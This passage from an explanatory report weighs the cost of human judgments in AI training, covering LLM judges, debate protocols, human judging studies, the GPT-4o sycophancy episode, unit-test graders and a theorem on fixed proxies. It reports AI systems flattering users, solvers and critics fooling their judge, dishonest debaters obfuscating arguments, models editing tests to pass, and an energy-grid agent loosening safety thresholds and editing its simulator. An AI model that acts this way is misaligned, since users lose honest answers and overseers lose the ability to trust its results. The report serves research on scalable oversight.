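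Old human labels remain useful if only the share of correct answers has changed. Suppose that share rises to 80% while the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The raw score is then 76%, which the 1978 formula correctly adjusts to 80%. Prediction-powered inference would give 74% if the developer reused the old adjustment of minus two points. Lee, Zeng and colleagues therefore recommend the 1978 formula when the labelled answers come from a different time or source than the tested ones. A developer can use that formula for quick estimates between checks, and use prediction-powered inference with fresh labels for the final figure.

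A small check can detect a large change in a judge's error rates. Among 100 fresh answers, about 40 would be incorrect. A judge with 80% specificity would pass about 8 of them, while one with 60% specificity would pass about 16, a difference of three standard errors. The everyday assistant's developer could therefore split the 1,000 comparisons into five checks of 100 during training and one of 500 on the final policy. The final check would have a standard error of 2.2 points without AI help.

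The check is also worth repeating when the provider updates the judge model, the developer edits the judge's prompt, or the assistant starts to receive a new kind of question. A sudden rise in the AI score is another good reason to repeat it, because people have to read the answers to tell real progress from a newly exploited weakness. The developer should keep all these labels out of the training data and the judge's prompt, because a judge trained or prompted with them will look more accurate than it is.

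## Budgeting judgments for work too large for a person to assess whole

All the checks so far work only if a person can read an answer in a few minutes and usually tell whether it is right. Long pieces of expert work meet neither condition. Suppose an AI agent drafts a tax plan for a company with forty subsidiaries, and an accountant needs 16 hours to review it. At $90 an hour plus the fee of one third, one verdict costs $1,920, so the whole $40,000 buys about 20 verdicts. The accountant may also miss the one wrong step that makes the whole plan fail.

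*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that carries out a social science project. The agent might calculate hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and report only the most surprising one. Even an expert would find it very hard to judge such a project from the full output.

Step labels save only the reading after the first mistake. People can instead judge a small part of the work, if something else picks the right part. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, a second AI system helps pick it. One system defends a claim, the other attacks it, and they narrow their disagreement to a point that a person can settle. The method relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

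### One step out of a million

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how much of a debate the judge has to read. Two AI systems debate a yes-or-no question about an input of n bits, writing messages in turn, one arguing for yes and the other for no. The judge then reads some bits of the input and the messages, choosing each bit based on the earlier ones, and names the winner. The rules are valid if the correct side can always win, whatever the other side writes. The *debate query complexity* of the question is the smallest number of bits a judge needs to read under any valid rules. This number does not include the length of the debate or the debaters' computing power.

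Suppose a circuit of s simple steps, called gates, can answer the question. Each gate combines two bits into one, for example by giving 1 only if both are 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the judge then needs at most

log₂(s) + 3

bits. Their method is *cross-examination*:

1. The defender claims that the answer is no (0) and writes down the value of every gate.
2. The challenger either accepts this or names one gate. The complaint is that the gate's value doesn't follow from its two inputs, or that the final gate's value is 1.
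3. The judge reads the number of that gate, the value the defender gave it and the values of its two inputs, and checks that single step.

The honest side always wins. If the true answer is no, an honest defender writes the correct values, so every gate follows from its inputs, the last one is 0, and the challenger can't name a wrong gate. If the true answer is yes, a correct calculation ends in 1, so a defender who ends with 0 must have written at least one gate value that doesn't follow from its inputs, and the challenger names that gate. Reading the gate's number takes log₂(s) bits, and the three values take one bit each.

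For a calculation with 2²⁰ (about a million) steps, the judge reads 20 + 3 = 23 bits. Doubling the number of steps would add one bit. Twenty of the 23 bits are only an address, so a person acting as the judge would make only one judgment, on whether one value follows from two others.

No other method can do much better. If the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit input, the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits, because with fewer, all the possible reading paths together can't cover the whole input. For a million-bit input, the minimum is about 20 bits. Letting the judge choose bits at random lowers it by at most three.

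The main theorem is that the questions a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to log n are exactly the class PSPACE/poly. These are the questions a computer could answer with unlimited time and a crib sheet for each input size, where the memory and the crib sheet grow no faster than some fixed power of n. The class includes some very hard questions, such as which player can force a win from a given position in Hex on a large board. The proof uses cross-examination again. Researchers already knew that debates with a reasonably fast judge could settle these questions, so the defender writes out that judge's calculation and the challenger points to a mistake in it.

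The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. This hardly matters for an ordinary circuit, since each side only has to run the calculation, but for Hex on a large board the debaters might need more computing time than anyone will ever have. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) had already dealt with part of this problem. Its protocols need a fixed number of human judgments however long the calculation is, and an honest debater does little more work than solving the problem would take. The protocols also allow for human answers that vary at random, but they cover a narrower class of problems than the theorem does.

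### Flaws that neither debater can find

Cross-examination works only if the challenger can find the faulty step. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, reports tests with human debaters and judges in which a dishonest debater could often keep the challenger from finding it. In this *obfuscated arguments problem*, the dishonest debater built an argument that both sides knew to be wrong, although neither knew where the mistake was.

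Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits. Quick tests show that it is a product of smaller primes, but finding those primes is far harder. Suppose a dishonest debater says that it has no prime factors, picks a number X, and makes two claims, that there is no prime factor below X and that there is none above it. An honest challenger can reply only that at least one of the two claims is false, because a challenger who could always tell which could also find the factors by repeatedly narrowing the range.

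Barnes and Christiano didn't think this particular example would defeat debate in practice. They were more worried that they could build similar arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. The method is to pick a sub-claim that would support the wrong answer and has about a 50% chance of being true, argue for it, and repeat. After enough rounds, the argument probably contains several false claims, and nobody knows which ones.

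An honest argument can look much the same to the judge, because it may also be long and a dishonest challenger can insist that it contains a mistake somewhere. If the judge checks one step at random, it will be correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the dishonest one. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would expose a flaw, either because the argument is short or because its conclusion would fail only if many steps were wrong.

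### Arguments that survive a few errors

The protocol Li and colleagues published in October 2026 forces the defender to use arguments of the second kind. In their example, the claim is that a statistical assumption is justified, and both sides agree that this is true if most of the 99 papers on the subject are correct and support the assumption.

Suppose the defender says that 66 of the papers do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so the defender must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. The challenger doesn't need to know which ones, because a paper picked at random from the 66 has at least a 17/66 chance (just over a quarter) of being one of them.

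Now suppose the defender says that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim. A single error could overturn the majority, and a random pick might find that error only one time in 50. The protocol lets the challenger object that such an argument is too fragile, and the defender then loses.

*Fractional block sensitivity*, written ρ, measures this fragility. To calculate it, one gives each sub-claim a weight of zero or more. Whenever reversing some set of sub-claims would overturn the conclusion, the weights in that set must add up to at least 1. The smallest possible total of all the weights is ρ:

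- With 66 supporting papers, it takes 17 reversals to overturn the majority. Each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4.
- With 50 supporting papers, one reversal is enough. Each gets a weight of 1, and ρ is 50.
- If all 99 sub-claims have to be true, ρ is 99.

The challenger picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. If the conclusion is wrong, correcting the defender's false answers would overturn it, so the weights of those answers add up to at least 1 out of a total of ρ. The challenger therefore picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

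The whole protocol repeats this over d levels:

1. The defender splits the claim into q sub-claims and says which are true. By a rule agreed in advance, these answers must imply the claim.
2. The challenger calculates ρ. If it is above the agreed limit, the defender loses.
3. Otherwise the challenger picks a sub-claim at random by weight, and the defender splits that one in the same way.
4. After d levels, a person judges the last sub-claim. The defender loses if the person disagrees with the defender's answer.

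One run exposes a false claim with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ. With q = 99, ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is 1 in 64, whereas the full tree has 99³ = 970,299 final sub-claims. The amount of checking therefore grows as ρᵈ instead of qᵈ, before constants and logarithmic factors, which matter for a budget. At that minimum probability, the developer needs 191 runs for a 95% chance of catching a false claim, because all 191 miss it with a probability of (63/64)¹⁹¹, or about 5%.

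The number of runs rises quickly with depth, reaching 3,067 at five levels. The protocol also saves very little when every step has to be right, as in a long proof, because ρ is then as large as q.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes an earlier method in which the challenger estimates the probability of each sub-claim. It handles the same class of problems, but its guarantee holds only on average over many questions, while the new method's guarantee holds for every question.

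### Who answers the queries

People don't necessarily have to answer all 64 queries about human judgment. In the protocol Li and colleagues describe, a person answers one query at the end of each run. The debaters also need to know what people would say, since an honest defender has to give correct answers to all 99 sub-claims at every level. In practice, they would presumably predict people's answers themselves.

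Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound that matches the protocol's cost. They treat an honest challenger and the judge as a single checker, show it the whole tree of sub-claims and let it choose each query in the light of the earlier answers. If every level has a sensitivity of at least ρ and all the final sub-claims are different, a checker that is right with probability 1 − ε needs at least

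(1 − 2ε)ρᵈ

queries. In the example, 95% reliability takes at least 58 queries, so 191 runs are within a factor of about three of the best possible. The bound assumes that the checker can learn about human judgment only by asking for answers.

The bound counts the challenger's queries together with the judge's, so it doesn't prove that people must answer 58 questions. Li and colleagues note that the 2023 protocol would need only one human judgment here, but its computing time would be proportional to qᵈ. An AI challenger could check all 970,299 final sub-claims against its own predictions and show a person only the one it disputes. If each prediction costs one cent, this search would cost about $9,700. With five levels, the tree has 9.5 billion final sub-claims, and the same search would cost $95 million.

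Computation can replace most of the human judgments when the tree of sub-claims is shallow. But if the challenger and the defender make the same mistake about what people would say, no person sees the faulty sub-claim.

### From queries to hours

Suppose an accountant can settle a final sub-claim in seven minutes, for $14. The 191 checks then take 22 hours and cost about $2,700. Reading the company's whole tax plan costs $1,920, so random checks are the wrong choice for a plan of that size unless a full reading would probably miss the mistake. Random checks make sense for much larger work. Checking all 970,299 sub-claims would take 113,000 hours.

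Seven minutes may also be too short. A sub-claim such as "this paper is correct" could take days to judge, and splitting it once more multiplies the number of runs by about four.

Human error is a bigger problem. In the arguments Barnes and Christiano studied, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to side with the honest debater, and they thought this was probably too much to expect. If accountants get 5% of sub-claims wrong, an honest defender would fail about ten of the 191 checks. If one failed check lost the debate, honest defenders would almost always lose.

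An honest defender fails 5% of checks, and a dishonest one may fail only 6.4%. Telling them apart by counting failures, with 95% reliability in both directions, takes about 2,900 runs, even if the developer knows the 5% rate exactly.

Getting second opinions only on the failed checks costs much less. Suppose the defender loses only if three accountants, working separately, all reject the same sub-claim. An honest defender then loses about 3% of debates. Catching a false claim 95% of the time takes 223 runs plus about a dozen further opinions, or roughly 235 judgments for $3,300. This works only if the accountants' errors are independent. If all three learned the same outdated rule, the extra opinions won't correct the mistake.

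### How well people judge debates

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test with human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. The questions were about science fiction stories that the judges couldn't read. Each debater defended one of two answers and could quote short passages from the story. In the control condition, called *consultancy*, the judge talked to a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

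Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies. The debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, accuracy did not differ significantly between debate (78%) and consultancy (80%). In a third of the wrong verdicts on human debates, the judge had stopped after one round or right after changing sides, so requiring one more round might prevent some errors with little extra work.

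Judges in the 2023 study gained an average of only 0.09 bits of information about the right answer per round. The 23 bits in the circuit example instead measure how much the judge reads.

In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people and AI models as judges of the same kind of debate. They wrote a true and a false statement on each of 100 points about science and technology, such as US policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements, with three turns each and at most 100 words per turn. The researchers recruited about 690 people through Prolific and kept 507 across five experiments, roughly half of whom started with the wrong belief about the general topic. Each person chose a statement, read one debate or took part in one consultancy,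 and chose again:

| Judges | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 92 people | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| 80 people | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| 72 groups of three people | Debate, then majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The 16-point gain for individual people is statistically significant. Debate moved 21% of them from the false statement to the true one and 4% the other way. Consultancy raised people's confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale without making them more accurate.

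Even so, 57.6% is a poor basis for oversight. With 92 judges, the standard error is about five points, so the figure isn't clearly above the 50% expected from guessing. The facts were also simple, and no outside expert had checked the statements. Among the AI judges, the drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be chance, but Gemma-3-4B's is too large for that. Carro and colleagues suggest that the AI judges had probably seen many of the facts in training, so debate had little to add. Using seven AI judges instead of three brought no reliable improvement.

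AI judges did better than human judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used debates about COVID-19. Models playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the humans.

Rhetorical tricks can make human verdicts worse. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged AI debates about detective stories with a known culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a trick such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was right. The researchers had kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect would probably be smaller in an average debate.

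Speaking order made a larger difference. People were right 63% of the time when the side with the true culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Showing half the judges each order would stop speaking order from favouring one side, though it wouldn't make any single judge more reliable.

Liu and colleagues planned 15 minutes per verdict and paid $4.50 for each, or $6 including a fee of one third. The number of verdicts a question needs depends heavily on the judges' accuracy. If judges are right 84% of the time and err independently, a majority vote of five is right 97% of the time and costs $30. If they are right 57.6% of the time, a majority vote needs about 115 judges to be right 95% of the time, which costs $690. Independence is again doubtful, because the same speech may mislead most of the judges.

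People judged a whole debate in all these experiments, whereas in the theoretical protocols they settle one small step, which could well be easier. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open question whether debates between real language models need as few queries as the theory predicts.

### Judgments for training the debaters

The theory assumes skilled debaters, but developers have to train them, which also requires verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems. The model wrote solutions and, in a second role, criticised them. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged every exchange eight times. The solver's reward was the share of those eight votes that favoured its solution, and the critic received the remaining share.

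Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6%, then fell as it learned to fool the judge. Adding a critic raised the peak to 74.7% and kept accuracy near that level for much longer. Training on the known correct answers reached 77.3%, which is 4.7 points above the peak without a critic, so debate closed about 45% of that gap.

Debate also let the critic exploit the judge. In early trials, its criticisms grew longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Limiting criticisms to 150 words fixed this but excluded explanations that might have helped. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) adds that, with untrained debaters, debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

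People could not have supplied these verdicts. Each attempt needs eight, so 20,000 human judgments would score only 2,500 attempts. An AI judge or a reward model therefore has to do most of the scoring.

Random checks of sub-claims would not provide much more training signal. The developer could check 20,000 claims once each, but with ρᵈ = 64, those checks would in the worst case expose only about 310 false claims, even if all 20,000 were false.

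### One purchase or a running cost

A reward model spreads its 20,000 judgments over every response it scores, until the policy changes too much. Debate needs fresh judgments for each new claim:

| Use of human judgments | Judgments per claim | Claims that 20,000 judgments cover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-examination, when the challenger can find the flaw | 1 | 20,000 |
| Majority of five people on a whole debate | 5 | 4,000 |
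| Random checks, three levels, no human error | 191 | 104 |
| Random checks, three levels, with second opinions | about 235 | 85 |
| Random checks, five levels, no human error | 3,067 | 6 |

The random checks all assume ρ = 4. With second opinions and one claim a day, 20,000 judgments last less than three months.

The everyday assistant's developer has little use for these methods, since people can read the assistant's answers whole and debate would only add to the reading. The tax assistant's developer might need them for company plans, but accountants charge $14 per judgment, so the full $40,000 would cover random checks on only 12 plans. A sensible first step is to have an AI challenger look for a specific error and pay an accountant to rule on what it finds, which costs $14 per ruling, or $42 with two further opinions. Random checks are worth considering only for the few very large plans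 that the challenger flags as wrong without locating the error, and only if the argument for the plan could still hold with a few errors. If every step has to be right, the developer would do better to ask for a simpler plan that an accountant can read from start to finish.

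## Telling whether cost has led to a weaker proxy

A developer who can't pay an accountant $14 for every verdict might train the tax assistant on free feedback, such as customers' thumbs-up clicks. Many customers can't tell a correct answer from a confident wrong one, so the assistant would learn to give answers that sound right. The general claim is that when good judgments are expensive, developers optimise a cheaper, less accurate measure of what people want.

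Cost is to blame for a weaker proxy only if cheaper human judgments would have changed the developer's choice. The use of a cheap proxy isn't enough to show this, because there are two other common reasons for using one. People may be unable to judge the work well, or the automatic signal may be more accurate than they are. For example, a developer would use a computer to check a long multiplication even if people would check it for free.

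| Why the developer uses a proxy | Effect of free human judgments | What would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good judgments cost too much | The developer trains on them instead | Lower prices, or more value from each judgment |
| People cannot judge the work well | None | Better-qualified judges and better tools |
| The automatic signal is more accurate | None, except as a check on cheating | A signal that is harder to cheat |

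Time limits make it hard to tell whether judges miss mistakes because of cost or because they lack competence. A judge who would find a mistake in an hour but has only five minutes looks incompetent, although the real problem is the cost of the other 55 minutes.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Four days later, the company began to withdraw it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

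OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to the company's early assessment, this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

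OpenAI doesn't give the weights, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than an honest one on the primary signal and 0.6 higher on users' clicks. If clicks have a weight of 10%, the flattering answer scores 0.12 lower overall. If they have a weight of 30%, it scores 0.04 higher, and training makes flattery more common. Flattery starts to win when the weight passes 25%, and the developer couldn't tell from the average scores that the weight was close to that point.

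Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's automated evaluations and in an A/B test that gave a small share of users the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' positive signals and later called this the wrong decision.

Cost is a poor explanation for the mistake, although clicks are cheap. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If one in a thousand of them rated one answer a week (an invented rate), OpenAI would get 500,000 ratings a week, which would cost $1 million to buy at $2 each. But OpenAI added the clicks to its existing signals without replacing a more expensive one. It already had the testers' opinions and gave them less weight than the A/B test. The missing evidence would also have been cheap for a company of that size. At $50 each, 500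 hour-long comparisons of the old and new versions would have cost $25,000.

The judges' competence explains more. Users knew which answer they liked when they clicked, but they couldn't yet know whether the advice would turn out well. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first and shorter account, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Its other remedies also change how it uses evidence. It now treats behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the A/B tests look good, and it is adding tests for sycophancy. OpenAI published both accounts within days of the event, and neither discusses budgets, so cost may still have influenced earlier decisions, such as which evaluations to build.

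### Rewards from automatic tests

Programming is the main field in which developers reward models without asking people to judge the output. The grader is often a set of *unit tests*, short programs that run the model's code and check the results. In early 2026, Barber and Denain of the research group Epoch AI drew on interviews and messages from 18 people who build or use such training tasks, and reported that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, including the grader. The grader can then score any number of attempts.

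Human graders would cost much more. Several interviewees wanted a model to succeed at least once in 64 or 128 attempts at a task, because it learns nothing from a task it always fails. If an engineer paid $50 an hour took 15 minutes to review each of 64 attempts, one round would cost $800. Three rounds would cost $2,400, more than a $2,000 task.

But developers would probably still use tests even if engineers reviewed code for free. Running a program is a better way than reading it to find out whether it works. A round of 64 reviews also takes 16 hours of reading, which would delay training even if the reviews were free. Free engineers would be useful for judging what the tests miss. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the tests, but some have better engineering trade-offs than others. So accuracy explains why developers use tests to check whether code works,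 and cost is a good explanation for why they rarely check much else.

Models also learn to cheat the tests. Barber and Denain's interviewees described models that searched for a published solution or looked at later versions of the project in which the bug was already fixed. Li and colleagues add that in slightly misconfigured training environments, models often edit the tests to always pass. They also cite 2025 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models that had learned to cheat in this way went on to act dishonestly and harmfully in settings unrelated to programming.

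This makes a faulty grader much more dangerous than a few wrongly scored programs would suggest, but it doesn't explain why the grader was faulty. The interviewees thought that making graders robust took many rounds of revision, and that managing contractors and checking their work was a bigger obstacle than finding experts. The company Mechanize estimates that training uses about $2,400 of compute per task, so an extra $500 spent on each task's grader pays for itself if it keeps about one task in five from being wasted.

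In fields without automatic tests, AI companies have bought expert help on a large scale. Ifeng's *Their New Job Is Teaching AI to Replace Them* (2026, in Chinese) describes a project in which several hundred people wrote example questions, ideal answers and detailed lists of what made the answers ideal. Each task took hours. The article puts total spending on such criteria at billions of dollars. Training on users' clicks would have been cheaper, so cost does not always drive developers to the cheapest available signal.

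### Ratings made in a few minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) seemed to show what happens when people judge difficult work in a hurry. Wen and colleagues trained models with RLHF and asked people to decide, typically within three to ten minutes, whether the models' answers were correct. Training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that people accepted, rose by 24.1% on a question-answering test and 18.3% on a programming test.

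The study's time limit applied to the people who evaluated the finished models rather than to training, although people sometimes cite the study as evidence that training on hurried ratings teaches models to mislead. For the question-answering test, the training reward came from a reward function based on Chatbot Arena.

The result itself is also in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they fixed and reran one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They argue that the original study doesn't show models learning to mislead people under ordinary conditions, though they don't dispute that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to do so. A planner should no longer rely on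 the two percentages.

Even without the bugs, the experiment could not have separated cost from competence, because that requires varying the time people have. One group could spend ten minutes judging each answer, and another could spend an hour on each of the same answers. If the second group caught most of the errors, the short time limit would explain why the first group missed them, and the extra 50 minutes would cost about $42 per answer at $50 an hour. If the second group missed just as many, extra time would waste money, and the developer would need other judges or better tools.

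### Teams that go without human data

The clearest evidence for the cost claim comes from smaller teams. Many new RLHF projects use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead of human data, which Lambert says is because human data is hard to get. No open model has come with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it, so each team has to collect its own data and develop its own methods. This can cost hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars.

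Many of the obstacles to buying human comparisons would remain even if the price of each one halved. Data companies give priority to large or famous customers, and customers have to book work in popular fields such as mathematics weeks ahead. Some companies have delivered what they owed only after customers threatened legal or financial action. A team also needs its training system ready when the first batch arrives, or the data will be out of date before anyone can use it. This developer's whole budget of $40,000 is 8% of the $500,000 that Lambert gives for a smaller contract, so the developer would probably have to recruit annotators directly.

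These teams choose a cheaper signal because human data is expensive and troublesome. Whether that signal is also weaker depends on the task. In the Google experiments on summaries and helpful replies, people liked policies trained on AI labels as much as those trained on human labels. Replacing human labels with AI ones probably does some harm for tone and humour, where the aim is to match users' taste.

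### What the laboratories spend

Large developers don't appear to be avoiding the cost of human judgment. *Feeding the machine*, a December 2025 article in The Verge, reports rough estimates from investors and insiders that AI companies spent over $10 billion on training data in 2025. About five companies paid for the vast majority of it.

More recent figures cover individual suppliers. Zhidongxi's *The AI "Data Factory" Behind OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026, in Chinese), which summarises a report by the news site The Information, puts Mercor's revenue at $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models. Mercor's annualised June revenue was $2 billion. It pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, or roughly $3.7 million a day at the June rate, which fits the $4 million a day that The Star reported in August. Hornstein and Weinberg's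 *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* puts the annualised AI-training revenue of Handshake, a competitor, at nearly $1 billion. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms.

Compute still costs much more. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That puts the 2025 figure near $17 billion, so one company's compute probably cost more than the whole industry's training data. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses were $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). These totals include the cost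 of serving customers. For research and development alone, Barber and Denain project about $19 billion for OpenAI in 2026.

This comparison measures something different from Zhu and Kang's estimate that labelling cost 3.1 times as much as compute in 2024, so the two need not conflict. Zhu and Kang divided the total revenue of the main labelling companies by the cost of the final training runs of six leading models. The revenue includes work for experiments and unreleased models, while the compute figure leaves out experiments and failed runs. Epoch AI found that final runs were a minority of research compute at all three companies it examined, including the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, so counting the rest could easily make compute the larger cost.

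Zhu and Kang also give figures for two projects. SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, needed $360 of compute and 600 high-quality annotations, which they value at $60,000. MiniMax-M1 used $500,000 of compute and about 140,000 training samples. At $100 each, human labels for those samples would have cost $14 million, 28 times as much as the compute, but Zhu and Kang note that the labels might have come from another model. If they did, the cost of human labels could well be the reason.

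In *A Stargate for Data*, Will DePue predicts that spending on data will grow to over $100 billion a year by 2030, with laboratories investing about as much in data as in compute. The forecast covers licences for private datasets as well as human work.

High spending suggests that leading laboratories can afford good judgments, and they pay experts when they expect the results to be worth it. The spending doesn't show that they buy enough, because a company can spend billions on experts and still train mostly on cheap signals. Much of the money also goes into building those signals, since laboratories pay experts to write rubrics and design tests, and models then train on these instead of on the experts' direct judgments.

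### How much a fixed proxy can contain

In all these cases, a developer with more money or better judges could in principle build a better proxy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that for a sufficiently capable AI system, no affordable fixed proxy is good enough.

Marklund and colleagues study *consequentialist* objectives, which score the outcome regardless of how the system achieved it. In their example, a coding agent maintains the software of an energy grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds and edits the simulator so that the code still passes. The score improves while a serious blackout becomes more likely. A developer could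 block this trick, but they argue that there are too many tricks to list in advance.

They start from the fact that a proxy can't contain more information about people's preferences than its designer supplied. If the designer supplies only 20,000 comparisons, that is at most 20,000 bits. They then calculate how many bits a safe proxy needs, and a simplified case shows where the number comes from.

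Suppose each possible outcome has a 1% chance of being safe, independently of the others. A random draw sorts the outcomes into L groups, and only one group is attainable. The designer has to finalize the proxy before anyone knows which group that is. The agent then finds out and brings about whichever outcome in that group scores highest on the proxy.

The proxy thus has L top choices, one per group. Suppose the designer wants the agent's choice to be safe at least half the time. A top choice made without information about people's preferences is safe 1% of the time, and raising that to 50% takes at least 2.3 bits. Information about one group doesn't help with another, so the proxy needs at least 2.3 × L bits in total. In effect, the designer has to supply a long list of safe outcomes because most will turn out to be impossible.

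The general theorem has the same form:

bits needed ≥ (1/a) × [V log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q))]

Here a is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome, taken for the most attainable outcome. V is the lowest acceptable average value, on a scale where 1 is the best possible. It can't be higher than the value of an agent that knows nothing and so does little. The quantity q is the average value that results when a capable agent pursues an arbitrary goal, plus half a standard deviation. With V = 0.5 and q = 0.01, the part in square brackets is again 2.3 bits:

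| Chance that the most attainable outcome is attainable (a) | Bits needed, at least | Cost at $2 per bit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,300 | $4,700 |
| 1 in a million | 2.3 million | $4.7 million |
| 1 in a billion | 2.3 billion | $4.7 billion |

On these assumptions, 20,000 bits can be enough only if a is at least about 1 in 8,600. Real comparisons provide less than one bit each, and if people pick the better response only four times in five, the costs are about 3.6 times as high. The value of q matters much less, since making it 10,000 times smaller multiplies the number of bits needed by about four.

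Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers. An outcome in their model is a whole future of prompts, data and logs, so describing one might take terabytes, and the designer might need millions or billions of them. But the formula counts only the bits needed to pick out some safe outcome, not the bits needed to describe it in full. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, picking one out takes about ten bits, however long its description is. The formula gives terabytes only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare. They may be that rare among all conceivable sequences of data, most of which are noise, but this is much less obvious for the futures a real agent could bring about.

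### Testing the assumptions

The theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. This is clearly false of people, who dislike nearly all blackouts for the same reasons. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes form clusters and everything in a cluster has the same value. The result then depends on the chance that the agent can reach at least one outcome in a given cluster. They argue that this chance may be no higher than for a single outcome, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together.

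The number of safe clusters a designer needs depends heavily on whether the outcomes in a cluster are attainable together or independently. Suppose a cluster contains a million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. If they are all possible or impossible together, the designer still needs about a million safe clusters. If the chances are independent, at least one outcome in the cluster is attainable 63% of the time, and the number needed falls to about 1.6. A broad cluster such as "the grid keeps running and nobody touches the safety thresholds" is presumably attainable in almost any world. The number of bits a safe proxy needs thus depends mostly on how well human preferences generalise, which nobody has measured for these outcomes.

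The model also assumes that the proxy contains no knowledge of the environment beyond what people's preferences imply. But a reward model built on a pretrained language model starts with a great deal of information about how the world works, so it may already exclude many impossible futures. The pretraining text also contains a lot of information about what people want. Both kinds of information count towards the total, and the developer doesn't have to pay for comparisons to get them. The 20,000 bits are therefore what the developer adds, and the whole proxy may contain far more.

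The theorem's other assumptions fit some systems better than others. Its agent knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest proxy score, while real training usually stops long before that. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that a model with frozen parameters isn't explicitly maximising anything when people use it, and they leave open when such a model is safe. A person who compares two tax answers mostly judges the text, not its later consequences, so the argument is less relevant there than to an agent that manages a company's tax affairs for a year and is rewarded based on the size of the final bill.

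Where the assumptions do hold, lower prices wouldn't solve the problem. If a safe proxy needs trillions of bits, the developer still couldn't specify one even if comparisons were ten times cheaper. The main constraint is then the decision to fix the proxy in advance and optimise it without restraint.

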